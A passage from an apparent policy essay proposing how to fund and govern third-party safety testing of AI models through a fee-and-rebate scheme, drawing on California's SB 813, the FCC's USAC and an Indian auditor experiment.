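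Some legislators have decided to include the companies openly. California's working groups under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. That is probably better than pretending to work without them, and competitors can challenge each other's claims. Industry has an even larger role in USAC, which is owned by an association of telecommunications companies. The FCC limits the risk of industry control by approving USAC's budget, appointing its board and forbidding it to make policy.

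Who pays the auditor may matter as much as who employs the experts. SB 813 lets a developer pay its own auditor at market rates, provided the amount doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to keep a client can still be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most, but an AI testing scheme could copy all of them.

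### A split between testers, legislators and the treasury

The most promising arrangement divides the power among a legislature, a technical body and a treasury. The legislature would set by statute the rate, the harms that count, the weights and the rule for moving the pivot. The technical body would test the models and publish the scores. The treasury would collect the fees and pay the rebates, with no say in the tests.

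Under the one-way rule from the AI example, changing the number is mostly arithmetic. An accountable official would still have to approve it, which would satisfy the American cases on private bodies and give developers someone to appeal to. The FCC's timetable suggests that approval need not take long. USAC submits its spending forecasts at least 60 days before a quarter begins and its revenue figures at least 30 days before.

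But the split moves much of the discretion into the choice of test, where few outsiders will notice it. In the earlier example of replacing a test, leaving developer B out of the comparison made the new pivot 2.7 points stricter. A statistician would make that decision, which is worth $30 million a year. The statute could require the technical body to publish its method for linking tests before it sees the results, and to use copies of models that can't change between tests.

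If the technical body were funded by a share of the fees, it would gain from high scores. A flat charge on developers' revenue would avoid this. A testing budget of $20 million would require a charge of 0.2 per cent on the industry's $10 billion in revenue. In the EU or California, the charge might count as a supervisory or regulatory fee, which is easier to pass than a tax.

One country could start alone, as France did with cars, and could use scores from a technical body that several governments share. It would still need its own pivot, because the neutral pivot depends on what its customers buy. Suppose developer A earns only 20 per cent of the revenue in a smaller country and E earns 25 per cent, while the other three have the same shares as before. The same five scores would then give a neutral pivot of 51.5 instead of 41.5.
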